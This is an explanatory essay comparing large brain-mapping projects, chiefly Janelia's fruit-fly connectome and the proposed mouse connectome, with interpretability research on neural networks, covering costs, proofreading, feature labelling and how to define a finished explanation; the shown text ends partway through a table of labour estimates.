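# Connectomics and large brain-mapping projects as models for organizing interpretability research

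## The three projects and the problem of interpreting neural networks

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps which nerve cells connect to which. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Both fields study very large networks of simple units whose connections no engineer designed individually, and some researchers in each field think the work is now too large for a single laboratory.

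Neuroscientists have acted on that belief several times since 2000. Janelia Research Campus in Virginia maps the nervous system of the fruit fly. The Allen Institute in Seattle surveys brain cells by fixed procedures and releases the data for free. The European Union's Human Brain Project set out to build shared computing tools and a detailed simulation of brain tissue, and became the subject of a public dispute over who should run it. Some interpretability researchers would now like to work on that scale. Whether the neuroscientists' experience can help them depends first on how similar interpreting neural networks is to mapping brains.

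### From a fly's brain to a wiring diagram

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends signals through another branch, the axon. Synapses are the contact points where one neuron signals to another. A connectome is a map of the neurons and synapses in all or part of a nervous system. The first connectome, of a millimetre-long worm with about three hundred neurons, took a decade to map by hand, as Jain and Lichtman recount in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026).

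A fly has far more neurons than the worm. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes how Janelia and its partners mapped about half of the central brain of one five-day-old female. They fixed the brain, set it in epoxy resin and stained it with heavy metals so that membranes and synapses would stand out under an electron microscope. The block was too thick to image in one piece, so they sliced it into slabs 20 micrometres thick with a heated, oil-lubricated diamond knife. Each cut destroyed about 30 nanometres of tissue. The loss had to be small because fibres run across the cuts, and a wide gap would have made it impossible to match the fibres on either side.

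In the next step, imaging, the microscope scans the face of a slab with electrons, an ion beam shaves off a very thin layer, and the microscope scans the fresh face. Repeating this produces a three-dimensional image made of cubes, or voxels, 8 nanometres on a side. The finest fibres in a fly's brain can be as thin as 15 nanometres, so the voxels could not be much larger. Imaging thirteen slabs produced 26 trillion voxels.

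Segmentation is the automatic division of those images into separate cells. The team used flood-filling networks, which start at a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). The team trained these networks on about five billion labelled voxels from two slabs, but they did badly on the other slabs because those looked different. Rather than label more tissue, the team used another kind of network to adjust the images until the slabs looked alike.

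Segmentation software can break one neuron into pieces (a false split) or fuse two neurons into one (a false merge). A cautious first pass at the fly's brain had a false merge rate of only 0.25%, but the expected length of fibre that one could follow without an error was just 163 micrometres. A second pass, which joined pieces aggressively, raised that length to 585 micrometres but left 27.6% of the total fibre length in segments with at least one false merge. Earlier projects had avoided this trade-off because false merges were so hard to repair, but Scheffer and colleagues accepted it because they had better repair tools. Software also had to find the synapses, because checking the roughly 60 million candidate connections by hand, at a thousand per person per day, would have taken more than 230 working years.

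Proofreaders then corrected the errors in the automatic segmentation. They first looked for cells with implausible shapes, a sign of a false merge, and separated them. Next they joined the biggest loose pieces until the main shape of each neuron emerged. Finally, they attached smaller fragments, starting with those that would change the wiring most, and left many of the smallest loose because attaching every one would have taken too much work. Proofreading took over 50 person-years of work across about two calendar years. The resulting wiring graph has about 25,000 neurons and 3 million connections, and fits in 26 megabytes.

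Once a neuron has been reconstructed as a shape with a list of partners, researchers still have to decide what type of cell it is. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the whole nervous system of a male fly. To assign cell types, the team scored neurons on the similarity of their shapes and of their partners, grouped them, and inspected the groups by eye. They had to keep repeating these steps because every new label changed the comparison of partners. They ended with 11,691 cell types for 166,691 neurons. Cell type labels take time to become stable. When researchers first matched the half-brain map to a second female brain, they had to revise more than 44% of the cell types. The later match with the male led to changes in only about 4% of the second brain's neurons.

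Even a finished map leaves things out. Scheffer and colleagues could not detect gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, and their images did not clearly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. They used the number of synapses between two cells as a proxy for connection strength, and acknowledged that it was not a true measure. Jain and Lichtman add that chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can reconfigure a whole circuit, often without any structural change visible under a microscope.

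### Weights, activations and features

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of small repeated steps. The units that perform these steps are called neurons, after the cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number, called its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

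Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, give an example from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons responds to cars, and its weights show how: it responds broadly to windows above wheels. With invented numbers, and a fixed threshold of 3, the arithmetic might run:

car = max(0, 0.5 × windows at top + 0.5 × wheels at bottom − 0.5 × wheels at top − 3)

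If a photograph gives window neurons at the top and wheel neurons at the bottom an activation of 4 each, the car neuron has an activation of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If the photograph is turned upside down, the wheels are at the top, the sum is −2 − 3 = −5, and the car neuron stays at zero. The window neurons, the wheel neurons and the weights that connect them to the car neuron form a circuit, a group of parts that jointly carry out one piece of the computation.

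A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers treat as representing one concept or property. In the car example, a single neuron represents the feature. Often no single neuron does, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. If the car neuron also responded to cats, researchers could not tell from an activation of 1 whether the picture contained a car or a cat, though they probably could from the pattern across all the neurons in that layer.

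Sparse autoencoders are a way of pulling such patterns apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activity of the first as a sum of a few ingredients:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations in one layer, b is a fixed baseline, each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is the amount of that pattern present for a given input. Training pushes the sum to match x while keeping almost all of the f's at zero. Each d is a candidate feature. In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of its language model Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge greatly amplified, and the model brought the conversation back to the bridge whatever a user asked.

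A person still has to look at what activates a feature and name it. Ba (2025), who applies sparse autoencoders to recordings from animal brains, notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that the method typically needs a person to label the components, and asks whether they are the true ones. The doubt is fair, since Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite findings that a sparse autoencoder's features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity, and that separately trained autoencoders can produce different individual features.

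*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides an interpretability researcher's work into two phases. The researcher first finds the smallest part of the network responsible for some behaviour, then gives each component of that part an explanation that a person can follow. For example, a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researcher runs many sentences of this form, records the activations, and switches components off one at a time to see when the correct name becomes less likely. The researcher then proposes what each important component does and tests the proposal with a further intervention. A good day's work might produce a diagram of a dozen components, with a tentative label for each and the measurements behind them, all about one behaviour of one model.

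So far, very little of this work explains a whole network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

### The three organizations side by side

Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, surveyed the large neuroscience efforts of the preceding decade, and the sums of money in the table come from that survey. The size row mixes labour with money, so its columns cannot be compared.

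| | Janelia's fly connectome | Allen Institute for Brain Science | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2006 (opening of the campus) | 2003 | 2013 |
| Funder | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft | European Union, with other partners |
| Legal form | Project team inside a private non-profit | Independent non-profit | Consortium under EU grants |
| Stated aim | A wiring diagram of the fly's nervous system | A map of the mammalian brain at the level of cells | Shared computing infrastructure and a simulation of brain tissue |
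| Size | 44 person-years of proofreading on the male fly | $100 million founding gift | About $1 billion |
| Present state | Active; male fly map in *Cell*, September 2026 | Active | Ended in 2023; its EBRAINS platform continues |

### Earlier comparisons of the two fields

The best-known comparison of the two fields is *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), in which Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network for millions of inputs, without noise, and record more later. He knows every connection and its weight. He can switch off any neuron or change any connection. He and his colleagues elsewhere can also study an identical network, so they all know that neuron 447 in layer 4c of the standard InceptionV1 is a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses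 access to it.

Parts of the list are weaker now, though the rest still holds. Olah compared about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 with some 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain, and concluded that researchers could simply study every neuron in those layers. But today's largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters. The advantage of knowing a network's weights has also shrunk a little, because Berg and colleagues provide software predictions of which chemical each fly neuron releases, which gives a clue to whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.

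Nearly all the labour in the fly project, from slicing the brain to the final proofreading, went into finding out what was connected to what. An interpretability researcher can get that information by opening a file. The work therefore begins roughly where the fly team's was ending, with deciding what each part is and what to call it. Voss and colleagues similarly observe that in their own field every weight and activation is easy to see, but it is hard to know what the values represent. This suggests, though they do not draw the inference, that neuroscience's precedents for naming and checking may be more useful to interpretability than its precedents for imaging.

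Other authors have noted that neuroscience and interpretability research share many tools. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that the linear probe, a simple test of whether some piece of information can be read from a network's activations, is essentially the same as a method that brain-imaging researchers already used. Ba used sparse autoencoders to separate two signals in the activity of single dopamine neurons, the value of a stimulus and how much it stands out, and he says that this work came before the method became popular for language models. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends neuroscience's methods to interpretability researchers, arguing that both fields face a complex system built for performance rather than transparency.

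Interpretability researchers are repeating old mistakes. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) observes that people who defend interpretability against its critics have mostly not noticed that cognitive neuroscientists dealt with very similar criticisms at length. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When an experimenter briefly silences a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, yet a finch with permanent damage to that region recovers. The sudden silencing upsets other regions downstream, so it is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. A related effect occurs in language models, where later components partly compensate when researchers switch off an earlier one. In both systems, the measured change combines the loss of the part with the response of the rest of the system.

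The extent of these problems is disputed. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes mechanistic interpretability as a sort of connectomics for artificial systems but questions whether neuroscience's tools are good enough for either biological or artificial networks. One reason it gives is that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand the circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons, for example, can be silenced in about a million different combinations. The typical case may be easier, and Hu and colleagues plainly think better-designed experiments can make progress, but the result counts against any plan that relies on testing every combination.

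Neuroscientists also may not want to help. In March 2026 Olah gave the keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, and asked the audience to join the work on language models. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written by an attendee, agrees with his arguments but reports that they were poorly received and that the audience applauded a hostile question. The attendee's explanation was that most researchers drawn to intelligent systems in general had already gone into AI, and those who remained wanted to understand animals. This is one person's impression, but anyone planning to staff a large project from neuroscience departments should take it seriously.

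All of these works compare methods, concepts or people. Fairhall compares ways of organizing research, but only within neuroscience. Lessons from the brain projects about how an interpretability project should be run are therefore mostly inference.

### What three cases can and cannot show

Three cases chosen with their outcomes already known are weak evidence for general rules. Janelia's fly project and the Human Brain Project differ in every row of the table above. The funder, the legal form, the aim, the animal, or the difficulty of the task could explain why the first produced what it promised and the second disappointed many neuroscientists. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. They also can't give a success rate, because people write histories of large, famous projects, while consortia that collapse early leave few records.

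The projects' results are hard to judge. Fairhall credits the Allen Institute's work on vision with the most complete description to date of cell types in the parts of the brain it covered, but says we still don't understand how those cells give rise to perception. Whether the work succeeded depends on which of the institute's aims one considers. The people describing these projects are also rarely neutral. The main accounts of the fly maps come from the people who made them, and Fairhall co-wrote the proposal for a mouse connectome that her article evaluates.

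The cases are better evidence that something can be done, because a single success is enough to show it. We now know that institutions can keep a partnership on one map for ten years. Comparisons within a project can also be quite strong evidence. Scheffer and colleagues measured their segmentation before and after aggressively joining fragments. The fly, the microscope and the team stayed the same, so the joining was the only plausible cause of the change in the error rate.

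Where participants recorded why something happened, a reader can check whether the same cause is present in a neural network. For example, the fly team needed proofreaders because software misread ambiguous images. A network's weights need no proofreading because they are exact numbers in a file. But a sparse autoencoder may well split one concept into several features or merge two concepts into one, which looks much like the fly team's problem. A proofreader who doubts a merge can check the original electron microscope image, though researchers have not yet agreed on an equivalent for checking features.

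## Choosing a target and saying when it is finished

A researcher who studies one behaviour can live with a few doubtful features. A funder who is about to pay for a million of them can't. Before a project grows, its organizers should be able to answer four questions:

1. Do researchers agree on a unit to count?
2. Does anyone know how many units there are?
3. Can outsiders check the result?
4. Can a pilot measure the cost per unit, and will that cost hold at full size?

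Neuroscientists now face these questions about the mouse, the next large target after the fly.

### The proposal to map a mouse brain

In 2020 *The Mind of a Mouse*, by Abbott, Bock and 23 colleagues, proposed mapping every synapse in a mouse's brain. It compared the project to sequencing a genome or surveying the sky, which are valuable because people keep bringing new questions to the same data. Its best evidence was Scheffer and colleagues' map of half a fly's brain, in which about half of the cells were previously unknown despite a lot of earlier work with other methods.

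A map of the mouse brain would list every anatomical type of cell and show which cells an axon preferentially contacts once it reaches its target, which can't be seen without an electron microscope. Later maps would cost much less because the equipment would already exist, so researchers could compare mice with different experiences, or healthy mice with mouse models of brain disorders.

Abbott and colleagues expected the first map to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and produce about a million terabytes of data. They warned that the greatest difficulties might come only after the map was finished, since no two mice have the same wiring and making sense of the wiring would require new theory. They are not neutral judges, since several build connectomes for a living and five sat on the committee that recommended the project to the US National Institutes of Health.

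The mouse brain does well on the first three questions. Its units are neurons and synapses, and a membrane marks where each neuron ends. It has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres of tissue. An outsider who doubts a connection can look at the image, as long as somebody pays to store it. The storage needed depends on the voxel size. At one byte per voxel, a mouse brain takes up about 86,000 terabytes with 18-nanometre voxels and nearly a million with the 8-nanometre voxels of the fly map.

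### What a mouse brain would cost

Three years after the proposal, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* backed mapping the mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, but estimated that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology available then. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapted Wellcome's figures into a budget of $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The total is far above the hundreds of millions of dollars that Abbott and colleagues had suggested.

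Payne, who works at E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a method to reduce proofreading, says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost. His own figures imply between 86% and 95%. Dividing the proofreading cost by 100,000 person-years gives $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, which is plausible for skilled staff, so the uncertainty is mostly about how much work is needed.

Imaging is easier to predict, because two teams have each imaged a cubic millimetre and recorded how long it took. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, extrapolated from these two projects and one newer system. In one pilot, six microscopes costing $250,000 each took six months to image a cubic millimetre. At that speed, a single microscope would need 1,500 years to image a mouse brain, but $100 million would buy 400 microscopes,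 which would finish in under four years.

The newer microscopes cost twice as much and are several times faster. Their builders estimate that four of them, running 65% of the time, could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. At that rate, the whole brain would take about 200 microscope-years. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Wellcome planned to run 20 microscopes for about five years. That is only 100 microscope-years, so the plan needed faster machines than any of these. Collins and colleagues also assume that the staining and slicing go well throughout the brain, and their $100 million pays for the microscopes but not for the people who run them.

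Proofreading is much harder to extrapolate, because it isn't obvious what the cost scales with. The male fly took 44 person-years. Multiplying that figure up to a mouse gives wildly different answers depending on the unit:

| Basis for comparing mouse and fly | Mouse ÷ fly | Implied proofreading, person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 420 | 18,000 |
| Size of brain, according to Payne | 6,500 | 290,000 |
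| Volume of brain, according to Collins and colleagues | 28,571 | 1.3 million |

The mouse's neurons are far bigger than the fly's, so a figure based on neuron count is probably too low. One based on volume may be too high, because a longer neuron does not necessarily contain more errors per cubic millimetre.

Data from mouse tissue give a better estimate of how much proofreading a whole mouse brain would need. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MICrONS project, which mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, spent 2.5 person-years on about 5,500 cells that the software had wrongly merged with others. If all 70 million neurons needed the same attention, the work would take about 32,000 person-years, not including the time needed to repair false splits.

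*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion, which happens to match the low end of Payne's range for proofreading.

Better software could quickly reduce this cost. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) added computer-generated neuron shapes to the training data of Google's reconstruction system. Errors on a reserved set of mouse axons fell by 4.4%, which they equate to saving 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years (157 ÷ 0.044). At the same cost per person-year, that is $250 million to $750 million,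 which is in the range of the 2020 proposal. This estimate extrapolates from a developer's own measurement on a small amount of tissue, so a funder shouldn't budget on it. But it shows that the price of a mouse connectome depends more on the software's error rate than on anything else.

Paying for pilots first therefore makes sense, and funders have mostly done so. The NIH started its BRAIN CONNECTS programme with 11 grants projected to total $150 million over five years. One of them, listed in HigherGov's *Brain Connects*, funds imaging 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a fiftieth of the whole, with methods that could scale to the rest. A later call for proposals, posted by the American university NJIT, was for methods that could map connections across the whole brain in a five-year follow-on period.

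A pilot has to run the whole process to be useful, because testing only the microscope, for example, tests just one of many steps. In Scientific American's *Mapping the Brain to Understand the Mind*, Lichtman explains that if a map takes 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of working, all of them will work only about one time in eight.

As of 2026, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest finished map by number of neurons is still that of the male fly. Januszewski and Rieger describe entire mammalian brains as "far out of reach", although Google has begun work on a small section of one. In December 2024, Payne predicted that E11 Bio's approach could map a whole mouse brain in five years, at a hundredth of the cost. He was also looking for partners, so it's sensible to wait for the larger pilots before accepting his prediction.

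### When a brain map counts as finished

A team with enough money still has to decide when to stop. The strictest measure of a connectome is synaptic completeness, the share of synapses for which proofreaders have fully corrected both connected cells. For two of the best-proofread maps that exist, Martinez and colleagues give figures of 36% (the fly half-brain) and 44.7% (FlyWire, a map of a whole female fly brain).

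Despite the low percentages, a connectome can still capture the strong connections between neurons. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* compares earlier and later stages of proofreading in one region of the fly's brain. The extra proofreading added synapses but did not necessarily change the relative strength of connections between neuron types by much. *The connectome of an insect brain*, on the fly larva, counts more than 99% of neurons as complete even though a quarter of the synaptic sites belong to no identified neuron. Most of these orphan sites are on small fragments of dendrite. A neuron usually contacts the same partner in several places, so leaving out the orphan sites is unlikely to miss a strong connection, though it could miss weak ones.

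Martinez and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop proofreading a wiring graph. They rebuild the graph at regular points in its proofreading history and calculate 15 numbers that summarize it, such as how tightly its cells cluster. Several of these numbers level off as proofreading continues. They fit a curve to each one, estimate its final value, and work out how many more corrections would bring it close to that value.

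If, for example, every 10,000 corrections halved the distance between such a number and its final value, it would get 95% of the way there after about 43,000 corrections and 99% after about 66,000. Going from 95% to 99% would take more than half as much work as reaching 95%, so the project might reasonably stop at 95%.

The team tried this on a zebrafish spinal cord that had received about 50,000 corrections. They estimated that the work was at least 85% complete, yet synaptic completeness was still below 20%. Both figures can be right because the overall shape of a graph can settle long before proofreaders have corrected every cell. But someone tracing a particular circuit could easily find it broken, and Martinez and colleagues say that such questions will need extra proofreading. The curves may also flatten because proofreaders have run out of the kind of error they were looking for.

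The method is also little help in setting the first budget, because its forecasts became stable only after about 56% of the necessary corrections had been made for the zebrafish and 70% of the recorded corrections for the fly.

### What to count in a neural network

A neural network's parameters are easy to count, but researchers disagree about which units an explanation should use.

Neurons would be convenient units to map because their boundaries are agreed, but so many of them respond to mixtures of concepts that a list with one label per neuron would be wrong about much of the network. Features avoid that problem, but the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how many it may use, which a researcher chooses before training it.

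A small invented example shows how. Suppose a network looks at pictures of coloured shapes, with ten colours and ten shapes, and represents each picture as the sum of two patterns of activity:

activity for a red circle = red + circle

An autoencoder with room for 20 features can learn the ten colours and the ten shapes, and reproduce the activity for every picture exactly with two features active at a time. An autoencoder with room for 100 can learn a feature for every combination, such as "red circle", and also reproduce the activity exactly, with only one feature active at a time. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the combinations when there is room for them. With room for 60, the autoencoder might learn the 20 simple features and 40 of the combinations, and which 40 could depend on its random starting values.

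Hu and colleagues cite findings about sparse autoencoders that suggest real networks have the same problem. Both lists are correct in the network of coloured shapes, but when two teams segment the same piece of brain and one sees a single neuron where the other sees two, at least one team is wrong, and examining the membrane can usually show which.

This makes it impossible to give one total or set one budget. If a label costs $10, describing the coloured shapes costs either $200 or $1,000, for the same network and the same accuracy. A team could choose one autoencoder and promise to label everything in it. That would be a good production target, but meeting it wouldn't show how much of the network the labels explained.

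Disagreement about units would be a bigger problem for mapping a neural network than it was for mapping the fly brain. Neuroscientists had to revise many of the fly's cell types after comparing two brains, but the map was still useful, and the team could trace neurons while the argument about types continued. In a neural network the connections are already known, so nearly all of the money would go toward identifying the units, which researchers still dispute.

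Outside checking is more promising. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a sceptic can run the same inputs and repeat every measurement. The sceptic can also use a feature's label to predict which new texts will activate it, and count how often the prediction is right. This tests the label, but it can't show that the feature was a sensible thing to label. Outsiders can run these checks on a company's private model only if the company gives them access.

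Pilot projects are likely to underestimate how much time explanations take. Researchers naturally begin with behaviours that seem to have a neat explanation, so the first dozen explanations probably take much less time than average. A fairer pilot would draw behaviours at random from a list the team had already published, and would record the hours spent on failures as well as successes.

### Prediction instead of a list of parts

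If researchers can't agree on what to count, perhaps they should judge their understanding another way. Jain and Lichtman doubt that evolved brain circuits will reduce to a simple model that a person can work out by hand, and they propose judging understanding by what researchers can do. The tests are whether researchers can simulate a circuit's activity, predict what will happen when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection, and generate artificial wiring that nobody can distinguish from the real thing.

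If the same idea were applied to a neural network, an explanation would be complete when it predicted the network's behaviour accurately enough. Jain and Lichtman don't apply it this way, but the standard is attractive because the list of 20 features and the list of 100 could both meet it, so researchers could go ahead with the project without settling which list is right.

As it stands, the test is too easy, because a copy of the network would pass it by predicting the network perfectly without explaining anything. The test needs some limit on the explanation, such as a maximum length or a rule that people must make the predictions from a written account without running the model. Any such limit is partly arbitrary.

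An explanation can also predict correctly for the wrong reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. Similarly, an account of a neural network might predict its answers to familiar prompts by a rule the network doesn't use.

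Interventions are a good way to catch a mistaken account of a mechanism, because someone who holds one will often be wrong about what happens when a researcher switches part of the mechanism off. Zanichelli and colleagues want brain models tested against controlled perturbations for a similar reason, since many different models often fit the same recordings. Such tests are slow and expensive in animals but quick and inexpensive in neural networks, so this is a rare case where interpretability researchers can easily hold themselves to a higher standard than neuroscientists.

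Average accuracy can mislead. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in 10,000, an account of the model that never mentions the danger can be right 99.99% of the time. The test has to include enough of these rare cases that missing them affects the score.

Someone has to choose the prompts and interventions, and no one can list every prompt that a language model might receive, so a score of 90% always means 90% of some sample. Such a score is enough to call a project finished when the target is one behaviour with a well-defined range of inputs, but not when it is a whole language model, because the result would depend too much on who chose the sample.

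### Two completion tests

A badly worded test for a network might read:

> The project is complete when the team has identified and explained all the important features of the model.

A better one might read:

> For one named version of an open-weight model, the team will publish an account, at most ten pages long, of how the model chooses the name that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A group outside the project will then write 500 new sentences of this form and choose 150 interventions, each of which switches off one or two components. Averaged over the sentences, 50 interventions must raise the probability of the correct name by at least five percentage points, 50 must lower it by at least five, and 50 must change it by less than five. Three readers from outside the project will predict the result of each intervention from the account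 alone. The project is complete if at least 80% of their predictions are right.

The numbers are invented, and a real team should set its own after a pilot and before writing the account. The groups are equal in size because most interventions may have little effect, and a reader who always predicted "no change" would otherwise score well instead of getting 33%.

The better test works whether the team describes the model in neurons, features or something else. It sets a total of 150 interventions, and anyone who downloads the model can repeat the measurements. The team can record how many hours it spent and use that figure to estimate how long the next behaviour will take, though one behaviour is weak evidence for how long a hundred would take.

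Another advantage of the better test is that a team can fail it. The first test doesn't specify how many things "all" covers, and it lets the team decide what is important after seeing what it managed to explain, so a team that labelled twenty features and a team that labelled a million could both claim to have passed.

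## Building a production pipeline

A project can have a good target and a fair completion test and still require far too much labor. When Janelia's fly project began, Gerry Rubin, then the campus's director, estimated that tracing every connection in the brain by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years. In Janelia's *Unveiling the Biggest and Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain Yet* (2020), he recalls knowing that the process had to become more than 100 times as efficient.

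The map of the male fly eventually took 44 person-years of proofreading, about 114 times less than Rubin's estimate. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Rubin's covered only the brain, while the male map includes the nerve cord. The 44 person-years also exclude the work of building the microscopes and writing the software. The saving is still very large, and the team's documents explain much of it.

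### From one column to a whole nervous system

Janelia's FlyEM project team, which maps the fly using electron microscopy (EM), started in 2008, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia*. The team first mapped a single column of the medulla, a part of the fly's visual system that consists of about 800 repeating columns. Sanders's *Envisioning a fly brain* reports that the resulting map contained 379 neurons and 8,637 connections.

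For that map, the team cut the tissue into thin sections and imaged each one. Janelia's *FlyEM Project Proposal*, which the team wrote in 2014 to request two more years of funding, describes two problems with this method. The team could not cut the sections thin enough, so the images were about ten times coarser in depth than across, and people lost track of fibres between sections. Proofreaders also had to look through the entire stack of images to check the software's work.

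The team therefore switched to microscopes that mill the tissue away with an ion beam, and tried them on seven columns. It expected these to include most of the medulla's cell types, with seven examples of each type that occurs in every column. The seven columns took roughly as long as the single column had. Proofreading was about five times faster for the same effort, but the team had changed the images, the segmentation, the order of the work and how it divided the tasks, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

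The half-brain map of 2020 came next. Its proofreading took 50 person-years, or about four hours for each of its 25,000 neurons, compared with 32 minutes per neuron for the male map. The four-hour figure assumes eight-hour days and about 120,000 working minutes a year.

This comparison makes the male map look somewhat better than it should. Many of its additional neurons are in the visual system, where proofreaders can compare many copies of the same cell. Berg and colleagues also report that almost all of the proofreaders had worked on earlier maps. New recruits trained for at least six weeks on a separate database before they could work on the real one.

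### A forecast that missed by three years

The team was less successful at predicting dates. In January 2020 Janelia expected to finish imaging the male by the end of that year and to complete a connectome of the entire nervous system by 2022. It released the male data in October 2025, so outsiders waited almost six years for the whole map instead of at most three. The paper appeared in *Cell* in September 2026.

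A shortage of labour did not necessarily cause such a long delay. In early 2020 Janelia had nearly 50 tracers and proofreaders, enough in principle to do 44 person-years of work in under a year. Instead, 29 proofreaders did the work over three years, an average of about 15 people working full time. Some of the larger group may have moved to other projects or left.

The team also received the work in pieces, first the right half of the brain, then the left half, then the nerve cord, and repeated every major stage of proofreading for each. Joining a new piece to one already proofread took care, because the software could easily fuse neurons that proofreaders had just separated. An organizer who divides the total labour by the number of staff will miss the waiting this causes. The waiting is an inference from the staffing figures and the order of the work, but it suggests asking for separate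 forecasts of labour and dates.

### How the bottleneck moved

The bottleneck of a process is the stage that limits its overall speed. In the 2014 proposal, the team planned to spend 55% of its effort on reconstructing circuits, 12.5% on improving the reconstruction software, and 11% on imaging.

Imaging had been a serious constraint until shortly before then. The proposal gives a simple formula for how much tissue a microscope can cover:

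volume imaged = volume of one voxel × voxels per second × seconds of imaging

The width of the finest fibres determined the voxel size, and the need for a clear image limited the scanning speed, though a new microscope had recently tripled that speed. The remaining way to image more tissue was to run the microscope for longer. At first a microscope ran for only a few days before it failed, usually because of the ion beam, and each restart could lose 100 nanometres of tissue, several times the width of the finest fibres.

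The team installed backups for power and water, monitored the beam so they could shut the machine down safely, and developed a control system that resumed milling without losing tissue. Runs then lasted two to three months and ended when the sample was finished.

At 3 million voxels per second, the speed later used for the male fly, a microscope that never stopped scanning would cover a cube 74 micrometres wide in three days and one about 230 micrometres wide, nearly the width of a fly's brain, in three months. Real microscopes are slower because they also have to mill. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image the male fly, but at the stated speed, scanning took only about three of those months. Milling, changing slabs and stoppages presumably took the rest.

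More reliable microscopes also let the team reconsider how fast to image. Slower imaging produces clearer pictures, which are easier to reconstruct, but it had been too risky while a microscope might fail before finishing the sample. The team also bought an X-ray scanner to find cracks and poor staining before committing a specimen to months of imaging. For the male map, the team examined 44 specimens in detail with the scanner and chose one.

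Once the images and segmentation had improved, marking synapses became the bottleneck. It had taken 10–20% of the time in the older process, and by 2014 it took almost half of the manual effort, even though it had not become slower. Suppose a sample once took 100 hours, 10 of them spent on synapses. If the total falls to 20 hours and the synapses still take 10, they account for half the time. From then on, even perfect segmentation could at most double the speed.

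### Checking the 2014 arithmetic

The seven columns contained about 50,000 presynaptic sites, where a neuron releases its signal, and 310,000 postsynaptic sites, where other neurons receive it. Marking them took 2.2 person-years, or about 44 seconds per site at 120,000 working minutes a year.

The proposal then extrapolates to a cubic millimetre of brain. It assumes one synapse per cubic micrometre, which gives a billion synapses, and a pace of one per minute. It puts the total at 7,000 person-years, but its own working year gives a higher answer:

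1,000,000,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 8,300 person-years

The proposal's assumptions matter more than the slip. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which describes the FlyWire map of a female fly, gives 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre for the fly and less than one for mammalian cortex. The density assumed in the proposal is a little high for a mouse and far too low for a fly. At the fly's density, the same volume would take more than 60,000 person-years.

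The pace of one synapse per minute is also doubtful. Marking both sides of a mammalian synapse takes 88 seconds, at 44 seconds per side, which would raise the total for a cubic millimetre to about 12,000 person-years. None of these corrections changes the proposal's conclusion that people could not mark the synapses by hand.

Janelia later mapped the nervous system of a male fly, which has 46 million detected presynaptic sites and 312 million postsynaptic ones, almost exactly 1,000 times as many as the seven columns. At the seven-column pace, marking them all by hand would have taken about 2,200 person-years. If marking was half of the manual work, the whole job would have taken about 4,400.

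| Estimate or result | What it covers | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin's first estimate | Tracing the brain by hand | 5,000 |
| At the 2014 pace, synapses only | Male nervous system | about 2,200 |
| At the 2014 pace, all manual work | Male nervous system | about 4,400 |
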